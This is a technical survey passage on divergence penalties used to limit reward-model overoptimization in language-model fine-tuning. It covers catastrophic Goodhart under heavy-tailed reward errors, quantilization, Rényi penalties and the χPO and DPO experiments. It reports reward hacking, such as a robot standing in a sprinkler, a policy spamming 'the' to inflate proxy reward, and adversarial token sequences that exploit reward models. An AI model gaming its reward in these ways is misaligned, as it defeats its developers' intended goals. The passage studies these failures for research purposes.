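KL also has strong guarantees when success is measured by the penalized objective instead of reward alone. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) study learning from a fixed set of responses and noisy rewards. They prove that with a KL penalty, the data needed to come within a given distance of the best penalized objective is inversely proportional to that distance. Ten times the accuracy requires about ten times the data, while maximizing plain reward would require about a hundred times the data.

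For the KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward, with a larger allowance where the data are thin. The algorithm also needs data that cover the KL-optimal policy well, and Zhao and colleagues prove that every method needs more data as this coverage gets worse. They obtain the fast rate without an allowance or any condition on coverage for generators whose second derivative stays above a positive constant, which include the chi-squared and mixed penalties. In their simulations, changing the reference policy's coverage altered the results under KL, but with enough data it made almost no difference under chi-squared.

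The Arrow–Pratt coefficient $A$ of the conjugate explains the contrast. The penalized objective is flat at its maximum, so a small reward error $e$ causes a loss that depends on the error's square. To a close approximation, this loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,e(y)^2 = \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{e(y)^2}{f''(t(y))}\,.$$

Squared errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, which produces the fast rate. With the chi-squared penalty, $f'' = 1$, so the loss depends only on the mean-square error under the reference policy, which generated the data. With the KL penalty, $A = 1$, so the loss depends on the mean-square error under the tuned policy, and coverage matters again.

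Online learning removes that difficulty because people keep judging the policy's new responses, so data accumulate on the kinds of responses it produces. Wu and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound, with the largest value of $A$ as its constant, for every f-divergence whose link is undefined at zero. This includes both directions of KL and the mixed penalty but not pure chi-squared. Their second algorithm avoids the computationally intensive step of calculating uncertainty by sampling more often the responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to the reward. Its shortfall falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds.

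Both sets of results concern the penalized objective, while χPO's theorem concerns true reward. The penalized objective is an easier target, since a large $\beta$ keeps both the learned policy and the best one close to the reference. A guarantee for true reward must add back the penalty on the policy one hopes to match. Under chi-squared, the total is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta) + \beta\chi^2$, and the best choice of $\beta$ reduces this bound to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\chi^2}$. This is the same product of error and divergence as in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

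Under KL, the same step requires lowering $\beta$, which lets the density ratios of the KL-optimal policy grow as fast as $e^{R/\beta}$. In the four-response example with $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the good rare response is 119 times as likely under the KL-optimal policy for the true reward as under the reference. DPO's failure in that example does not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' theorem, which would require far more than 100 observations.

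The right measure depends on the purpose of the penalty. If engineers want the model to stay close to the reference for its own sake, perhaps to preserve its fluency, the right measure is the penalized objective, and the fast rates for KL apply directly. If they use the penalty only because the reward model may be wrong, the right measure is true reward.

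## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the penalty needed to contain them

The bound $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ on reward-model error assumes that the squared error has a finite average under the reference policy. Even extremely rare responses can make that average infinite if their errors are large enough. Whether a penalty still limits the effect of these errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow.

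### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a reward distribution is the probability $\bar F(x)$ that a response from the reference policy has a reward above $x$. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ax}$, and light otherwise. The normal distribution has a light tail, while lognormal and power-law distributions have heavy ones. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a power-law distribution. The normal draws all lay within a range of less than 10, while the power-law draws included values around 400.

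The example below uses a Pareto distribution with tail index 3, so $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, but the average of $r^3$ is infinite. One response in a thousand has a reward above 10, and one in $10^{18}$ has a reward above a million.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. It shows that if $V$ is light-tailed and the error makes $U$ heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. As the divergence shrinks to zero, the average true quality of these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference's.

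The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold $x$ and raise the total probability of all responses with proxy rewards above $x$ to $c/x$, scaling them all by the same factor. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{x}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(x)} .$$

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $x$, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises, however large the gain $c$ is.

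In the Pareto example, suppose a policy moves 0.1 percent of its probability to responses with rewards above a million. These have an average reward of 1.5 million, so the overall average rises by about 1,500. The KL divergence is

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-18}} + 0.999\,\log 0.999 \approx 0.0345 - 0.0010 = 0.0335 .$$

Moving a millionth of the probability to rewards above a billion raises the average reward by the same 1,500, with a KL divergence of about 0.00005 nats. The chi-squared divergence instead rises, from $\tfrac12 \times 0.001^2/10^{-18} = 5\times10^{11}$ for the first policy to $5\times10^{14}$ for the second. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.0335 could raise the average reward by at most 0.22.

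True quality barely changes because the KL divergence is so small. If quality has a normal distribution, a divergence of $D$ nats can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, which is 0.26 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second. This part of the theorem holds even if the error depends on quality.

Increasing the penalty weight $\beta$ does not help when the reward is heavy-tailed. The KL-optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its normalizing sum $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no optimal policy. *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (2012) addresses the same problem in finance, where an analyst wants to raise the mean of a Pareto distribution while changing the distribution as little as possible. Exponential reweighting fails there too, so the paper replaces KL with a power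 divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the KL-optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ falls to zero. Under independence, the weight $e^{U/\beta}$ is a product of independent factors, $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so tuning shifts quality exactly as it would without error. This argument requires $Z$ to be finite at every $\beta$, which excludes exponential tails even though they count as light.

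Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They show that it can't be replaced by the weaker condition that the error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality $V$ is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and zero otherwise. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then belong to responses of middling quality, and average quality levels off at 1 as selection becomes stricter. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the middling range, better responses need a smaller error to reach a high score, so they dominate.) They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models seem to have light tails.

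Heavy-tailed errors can also make best-of-n sampling ineffective, even though it uses no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with up to 65,536 draws, giving quality twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal errors, the quality of the selected draw kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell, usually after 100 to 1,000 draws. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose mean is infinite, selection never noticeably improved quality.

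### The moment each penalty requires

The conjugate shows which penalties can contain which tails. By its definition, every density ratio $t$ and every reward $r$ satisfy

$$t\,\frac{r}{c} \;\le\; f(t) + f^*\!\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)$$

for any scale $c>0$. This is the Fenchel–Young inequality. Multiplying by $c$ and averaging over the reference policy gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;\le\; c\,D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f^*\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{c}\right).$$

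If the last sum is finite for some $c$, capping the divergence also limits the average reward of every policy within the cap. For chi-squared, with rewards measured from their average under the reference policy, the best $c$ gives the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz limit of $\sqrt{2\chi^2}$ standard deviations.

| Penalty | Growth of the conjugate at large $s$ | What the reward must have under the reference | Limits the Pareto example? |
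|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, total variation | infinite beyond a finite $s$ | an upper bound | no |
| Reverse KL | $e^s$ | a finite average of $e^{r/c}$ for some $c$ | no |
| Cressie–Read, exponent 1.5 | $s^3$ | a finite third moment | no |
| Chi-squared, mixed chi-squared | $s^2$ | a finite variance | yes |
| Cressie–Read, exponent 3 | $s^{1.5}$ | a finite moment of order 1.5 | yes |
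| Density ratio capped at $K$ | $K s$ | a finite mean | yes |

For a Cressie–Read exponent $p>1$, the required moment has order $p/(p-1)$. The construction from the proof gives the same threshold. With tail index $a$, moving probability $c/x$ above $x$ produces a divergence proportional to $x^{a(p-1)-p}$, which shrinks to zero as $x$ grows if $a$ is below $p/(p-1)$. Chi-squared ($p=2$) therefore also fails if $a$ is below 2. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) derives these moment conditions to protect a trained model against the worst shift in its data within a divergence budget. The same mathematics applies here because maximizing a flawed reward also means finding the most extreme average within the budget.

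If the moment condition fails, tightening the budget does not keep the average reward finite. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (Dommel and Pichler, 2020) proves that, for generators whose slope grows without limit, the condition is both necessary and sufficient when applied to the reward's absolute value. It also shows that doubling the budget at most doubles the highest attainable average when rewards are nonnegative. So if any budget allows an infinite average for such rewards, every smaller positive budget does too.

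A penalty weaker than chi-squared can contain many heavy-tailed rewards. A lognormal reward has finite moments of every order but no exponential moment, so any Cressie–Read exponent above 1 contains it while KL does not. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, studied this gap for risk managers who want to find the worst plausible expected loss. Around a lognormal model, even the smallest KL budget allows alternatives with infinite mean losses, while a power divergence allows only roughly lognormal tails. They built divergences in between, with generators that grow faster than $t\log t$ but more slowly than any power $t^p$ with $p>1$. For tails that fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$ with $\theta<1$, a generator that grows like $t(\log t)^{1/\theta}$ is enough. In fine-tuning, such a penalty would limit the average reward while allowing larger density ratios than chi-squared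 does. Choosing the generator requires knowing how the tail behaves far beyond the observed data.

### Capping the density ratio

Under the constraint in the last row of the table, no response can be more than $K$ times as likely as it is under the reference. The best policy raises the highest-scoring responses to this cap until their probabilities sum to 1, which means sampling only from the top $1/K$ of the reference distribution by score.

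Jessica Taylor proposed this procedure in 2016 as quantilization. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$, so its density ratio never exceeds $1/q$. In the Pareto example with $q = 0.001$, it samples from responses with rewards above 10 and averages 15, the highest average possible under a density-ratio cap of 1,000. Best-of-1,000 sampling obeys the same cap and averages 13.5. The quantilizer's KL divergence is 6.9 nats, about 200 times that of the policy that gained 1,500. A KL budget too small to allow quantilization would still allow far worse exploitation.

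If the reward model's average absolute error under the reference is a finite $k$, its average error under a $q$-quantilizer is at most $k/q$, however heavy the tail. If the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is also finite, the average error is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, because a quantilizer's coverage coefficient is $1/q$. At $q = 0.001$ the two bounds are $1{,}000\,k$ and about $32\,\varepsilon$, so the guarantee can be weak.

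*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines guarantees that assume less about the errors. Taylor's original guarantee applies when the proxy never underrates an action and the reference's average hidden harm is at most $k$. True performance is then at least the proxy score minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The guarantee fails if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, because a small net harm may then be the difference between large hidden benefits and large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may select only the harmful actions.

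Carey also tested quantilizers in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with human demonstrations as the reference. In all three, the quantilizers achieved more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only when controlling a simulated hopping robot, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied. The theory assumes exact access to the reference distribution, whereas Carey's quantilizers had to learn from a limited set of demonstrations.

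### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, since one outlier suggested a heavy tail but another diagnostic was consistent with a light one.

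Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm that changes tokens step by step to maximize Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, but Llama would produce it with probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A KL-regularized policy gives a sequence this rare substantial probability only if its reward lead is around $1{,}340\,\beta$.

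This is good evidence that these models' tails are light over the range that sampling covers, but weaker evidence about the range that matters for the theorem. A sample of 16,000 texts would most likely miss a group of wildly overrated responses that occurs once in a million attempts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also measured rewards, not errors, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely.

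To test whether training finds the policies in their theorem, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on an artificially heavy-tailed reward. They treated a reward model's score as true quality and added an error term that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. PPO adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses contained very large numbers of "the"s, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

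### Fine-tuning with a Rényi penalty

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,t(y)^\alpha .$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches reverse KL as $\alpha$ falls to 1, and at $\alpha=2$ it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so a budget on it becomes a cap on that ratio. For any finite $\alpha$ above 1, it is an increasing function of the Cressie–Read divergence with the same exponent, so a budget on one is equivalent to a budget on the other.

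Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a cap on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also bounds the average proxy reward when the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta>0$. The bound grows with the cap raised to the power $1/\theta$. It rules out an infinite average reward, but it does not show that a small cap permits only a small gain, because it includes constants that do not shrink with the cap.

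Zhang and colleagues then tested Rényi penalties in fine-tuning. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow instructions, then optimized it against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model for up to 1,500 steps. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model not used in training scored the responses to 128 held-out prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of the proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but at a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They tested every whole-number Rényi order from 1 (which is KL) to 10, always with a penalty weight of 1.

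With the transformed rewards and a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and leveled off. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with heavy-tailed random noise added to the reward and saw the same stability at orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They did not run this version with a KL penalty, so it cannot show that the higher orders caused the stability.

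In a further experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token IDs directly, without converting them to text first. Such attacks can find meaningless sequences with very high scores. Under KL, the score from the attacked model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and stabilized, and the attacked model's scores had a less extreme upper tail. These are scores of the policy's outputs during training, so they do not measure the reference policy's tail.

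The experiments suggest that higher-order Rényi penalties help, but the comparison is uneven because every penalty had a weight of 1. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so at equal weight the higher orders penalize a given policy at least as much as KL does. A KL penalty with a larger weight might also have prevented the collapse.

The theorem also does not cover these runs, because it assumes a budget and the runs used a penalty. The difference matters for Rényi divergence because its logarithm keeps the penalty small. In the Pareto example, the policy that gains 1,500 has a chi-squared divergence of $5\times10^{11}$, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is only 27.6. At a weight of 1, that policy still has a net gain of about 1,470. Changing the order does not help, because Rényi divergence of any order is at most the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is only 34.5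 for this policy. Higher thresholds bring still larger net gains, so under any heavy tail the penalized objective has no maximum at any order or weight. A chi-squared penalty avoids this problem. At any weight $\beta$ above 0.5, its optimal policy in the Pareto example gains exactly $0.75/\beta$. An engineer who expects heavy tails should therefore use Rényi divergence as a hard limit, or penalize the power divergence without the logarithm.

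### Bounded and clipped rewards

A language model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Developers can also clip the reward to impose a much lower maximum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.0335 can raise the average reward by at most 0.13, and catastrophic Goodhart in its original form is impossible.

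Clipping rewards is harmless if the very large values are errors, but a mistake if they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns have heavy tails, and clipping removes the agent's incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

The choice of divergence still matters when clipping is appropriate. Suppose an engineer clips the Pareto rewards at 10 and sets $\beta = 1$, and the reference produces a response with the maximum reward once in a thousand attempts. Reverse KL raises the share of such responses to 56 percent, while chi-squared raises it to 0.95 percent. If the reward model has overrated these responses, more than half of the KL policy's output consists of mistakes. This failure comes from poor coverage rather than heavy tails, since every moment of the clipped reward is finite.

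## What training experiments show about overoptimization and diversity

The calculation with clipped rewards gave reverse KL and chi-squared the same penalty weight. Many experiments do the same, which confounds the effect of a penalty's shape with that of its strength. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the reverse KL policy is 1.95 nats from the reference and the chi-squared policy is 0.09 nats from it. If the reward is wrong, the chi-squared policy does less damage mostly because it stays so close to the reference, and a larger KL weight would have much the same effect.

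### What makes a comparison fair

Measuring proxy reward per unit of divergence does not solve the problem, because each penalty does best when measured by its own divergence. Among all policies at a given KL divergence, the KL-penalized one has the highest proxy reward by construction, and the same is true of the chi-squared-penalized policy at a given chi-squared divergence. In the example, a KL weight of 2.48 gives a proxy reward of 0.46, the same as chi-squared with a weight of 1. At that reward, the KL policy is closer to the reference in KL (0.082 against 0.091) but farther in chi-squared (0.177 against 0.160).

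Comparing true quality at equal proxy reward is more informative. If the rare response is really worth 0 instead of 5, the chi-squared policy earns a true reward of 0.167 and the KL policy earns 0.121. If the rare response is really worth 5 but the middle one is worth 0, the KL policy earns 0.339 and the chi-squared policy earns 0.293. Which policy does better depends on which responses the proxy misjudges, so an experiment also needs errors like those of real reward models.

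A fair study therefore trains each penalty at several weights and compares true quality at matched proxy reward, at matched KL divergence, or at each penalty's best weight. It should also choose checkpoints by the same rule for every penalty, since a method that peaks early looks much worse at its last checkpoint than at its best. Few studies do all of this, and the Rényi runs described earlier all used a single weight.

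### χPO against DPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. Both methods started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that could already summarize. GPT-4o judged the final summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
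|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, where the two methods are practically tied. χPO outperforms DPO when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker. At a tenth of the usual weight, DPO collapses, while χPO still wins about half its comparisons. Long training also hurts χPO, which loses 8.5 points between one epoch and four at the usual weight.

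Comparing the methods at equal weights favors χPO, because its mixed penalty is twice as strong as KL alone even close to the reference. Huang and colleagues measured a much smaller KL divergence for χPO at the same $\beta$. They didn't report DPO at weights above 0.05, so a stronger KL penalty might also have prevented DPO from degrading over four epochs. The experiment shows no clear difference between the methods at their best settings, and mainly shows that χPO tolerates bad settings. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but the weights in the table differ only by a factor of ten.

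In two of the table's settings, a simpler change to DPO gains more than switching to χPO. After four epochs at the usual weight, switching adds 10 points, whereas stopping DPO after one epoch would have added almost 18. After one epoch at the lower weight, switching adds 36 points, while restoring DPO's usual weight adds 41.

However, it is hard to know when to stop training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tracked DPO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply. Engineers would normally choose a checkpoint by its loss on held-out comparisons, but doing so here led to the wrong one, and higher losses even tended to accompany better win rates. Early stopping therefore requires generating and judging responses at each checkpoint.

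In the same work, Barla and colleagues tested χPO on larger models, which they trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between responses from many models, including GPT-4. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the trained models' responses against those of the starting model. At its best epoch, χPO won 70.7 percent of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B and 82.8 percent with Mistral-7B. DPO with an added supervised loss won 69.7 and 72.4 percent, and PEPO, Barla and colleagues' own method, won 76.1 and 87.2 percent.

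PEPO keeps the KL penalty. It trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and gives a response high probability only if all of them do. So in this experiment, measuring uncertainty through disagreement between policies worked better than changing the divergence. The evidence is thin, with one training run per method and a single setting for χPO. Barla and colleagues report plain DPO only as curves over training, so there is no exact difference between χPO and DPO to compare with the one on TL;DR.

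UltraFeedback also violates χPO's assumption that the reference policy produced the data. Barla and colleagues show the consequences in an example with three possible responses. The best response made up 93 percent of the data, but the reference policy produced it only once in 4,000 attempts. With $\beta = 0.001$ and an average reward lead of 0.5, χPO's ceiling on the density ratio is about 501, so it could give the best response at most an eighth of the probability, and it failed. DPO also failed, because it overrated a response that was rare in the data. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO beat DPO. The chi-squared penalty treats responses that are rare under the reference policy as uncertain, which is a mistake if labelers have compared them thousands of times.

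### Reward-hacking environments

Laidlaw and colleagues came closer to a fair test by trying a range of weights for each penalty, with five training runs per weight, and reporting the true reward at the best weight. They used the traffic and diabetes simulations and added a pandemic simulation whose proxy reward leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause. The fourth task was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The fifth was ordinary RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward.

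The table shows median true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is always better. "Visits" marks penalties on the occupancy measures described earlier. In RLHF, these penalties are the same as penalties on actions.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
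| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Using a penalty at all matters most, followed by the choice of what the penalty compares. In RLHF, training without a penalty lowered true reward by 7.2 points relative to the base policy, while the difference between chi-squared and KL was 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. In glucose control, applying the KL penalty to state visits instead of actions improved the result by 24.5, and then replacing KL with chi-squared added only 1.3.

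Chi-squared beats KL in all four columns for visits, by more than the typical spread between runs, but the gain is large only for the tomato robot. When the penalty counted situations but not actions, KL did better in traffic and in the pandemic. Chi-squared and visit-based penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights, which fits the χPO results.

Nobody could choose the best weight this way in practice, because doing so requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues raise this objection in their robust follow-up, which trains against the worst of all rewards that have an assumed correlation with the proxy. They chose that correlation by worst-case return instead, using 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the tomatoes and RLHF. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive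 on the true reward.

Liu and colleagues' method maximizes worst-case return, so its advantage on that measure is largely to be expected. For a more convincing test, they drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations and scored the finished policies on all of them. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the robust policies had higher average scores and less variation over a wide range of correlations. Some of the improvement did not come from the objective. Both methods use a separate network to estimate density ratios, and Laidlaw and colleagues had trained theirs only briefly. Training it longer made the older method more robust too, and its policies spent much less time in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

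### Diversity in the earlier experiments

The first experiments with other divergences focused more on variety than on errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues found with f-DPO that reverse KL gave the best alignment scores and the least varied text, while forward KL gave the lowest scores and the most varied text. Jensen–Shannon kept most of reverse KL's alignment and produced more varied text. Go and colleagues similarly found with f-DPG that no divergence was best at everything, but Jensen–Shannon struck a good balance and often beat forward KL by a wide margin. Han and colleagues reported that some f-PO losses outperformed DPO on standard chat benchmarks, which score quality and provide little information about variety.

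Only the f-DPO results concern a penalty on leaving the reference. The strength problem applies to them because, with the generator given earlier, Jensen–Shannon is only half as strong as KL near the reference at the same weight. f-DPG and f-PO train toward a fixed target, so their results are poor evidence about which penalty best limits overoptimization of a faulty reward.

### Training on checkable answers

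Since 2025, much of the interest has moved to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and database queries. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which leaves less room for overrated responses. The usual complaint is that training makes the model's responses less diverse. It raises the chance that a single attempt is correct, but may lower pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

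In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute this loss to using reverse KL or no penalty at all. Their baseline is GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. DAPO is a variant with looser clipping. In their method, the starting model first attempts every training question eight times. It is then trained only to preserve its old behavior on the questions it nearly always got right, and trained on reward with no penalty on the rest.

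Preserving the starting model's behavior is simple with forward KL. It averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the starting model's responses, and only $-\log\pi$ depends on the policy being trained, so minimizing it amounts to supervised training on stored answers from the starting model. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on queries from the Bird benchmark. Spider is a different query benchmark, and the last column averages multi-attempt scores on six mathematics tests.

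| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL with stored answers | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
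| Jensen–Shannon with stored answers | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Reverse and forward KL perform equally well on Bird itself. The large differences appear on tasks outside the training data, where forward KL and Jensen–Shannon preserve much more of the model's earlier abilities. When Li and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, the average multi-attempt score was 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

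Besides changing the divergence, the new methods use some questions to rehearse stored correct answers and the rest for further training, and no run gives reverse KL the same advantages. The amount of rehearsal matters about as much as the generator. When Li and colleagues used every question for both purposes, pass@16 with Jensen–Shannon rose from 72.4 to 76.6 on Bird and from 84.1 to 90.3 on Spider, while single-answer accuracy on Bird fell from 62.8 to 57.4. The experiment is good evidence for rehearsing old answers but weaker evidence against reverse KL.

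*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also found that forward KL worked much better than reverse KL, but its anchor is an adjusted copy of the current policy, which the model has no reason to imitate exactly. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies a flaw in the usual way of adding KL to GRPO. The penalty enters the loss token by token, so the gradient omits the effect of each token choice on the divergence of everything that follows. Some of the poor results for reverse KL may therefore come from this implementation flaw.

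### Why diversity disappears

At the exact optimum, as shown earlier, equally rewarded answers keep their relative frequencies under reverse KL. Something else has to explain the collapse.

One possible cause of lost diversity is a model too limited to represent the optimal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, which choose each symbol based only on the previous one, and rewarded valid outputs. With a KL weight of 0.02, 99.6 percent of outputs were valid, but the model produced very few different ones. Its total variation distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70, although another bigram model reached 0.36. The bigram model closest to the ideal in forward KL kept the variety, but only 43 percent of its outputs were valid. The terms "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" apply here because the model cannot match the target. Large language models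 are far more flexible, so the effect should be weaker in them.

Reverse KL can also be small when a policy has lost much of the reference's variety. Suppose a group of answers makes up 10 percent of the reference's output, and fine-tuning cuts the group's probability to one in a million. Reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, while forward KL is 1.06. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both during training and found this kind of gap. Raising the penalty weight quickly reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly. Very strong penalties brought the two values together, but also suppressed useful exploration along with harmful drift.

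Unequal success rates are another cause of collapse, even under forward KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups responses by strategy and proves that one strategy can still take over under a forward KL penalty if its reward lead is large relative to the penalty weight $\beta$. If the best strategy starts with 20 percent of the probability, it reaches 99 percent at a lead of about $80\beta$ under forward KL, compared with $6\beta$ under reverse KL. But $\beta$ is often so small in this kind of training that the lead can exceed even $80\beta$. For example, if one strategy succeeds 90 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, the lead is $300\beta$ when $\beta = 0.001$.

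*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself causes the collapse, because maximizing average reward pushes the policy toward a single outcome and a KL penalty only counteracts this. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) instead specifies the desired variety directly, by removing wrong answers from the reference policy and using f-DPG to train toward the distribution that remains. Choosing among a family of divergences between the two directions of KL then trades precision against diversity.

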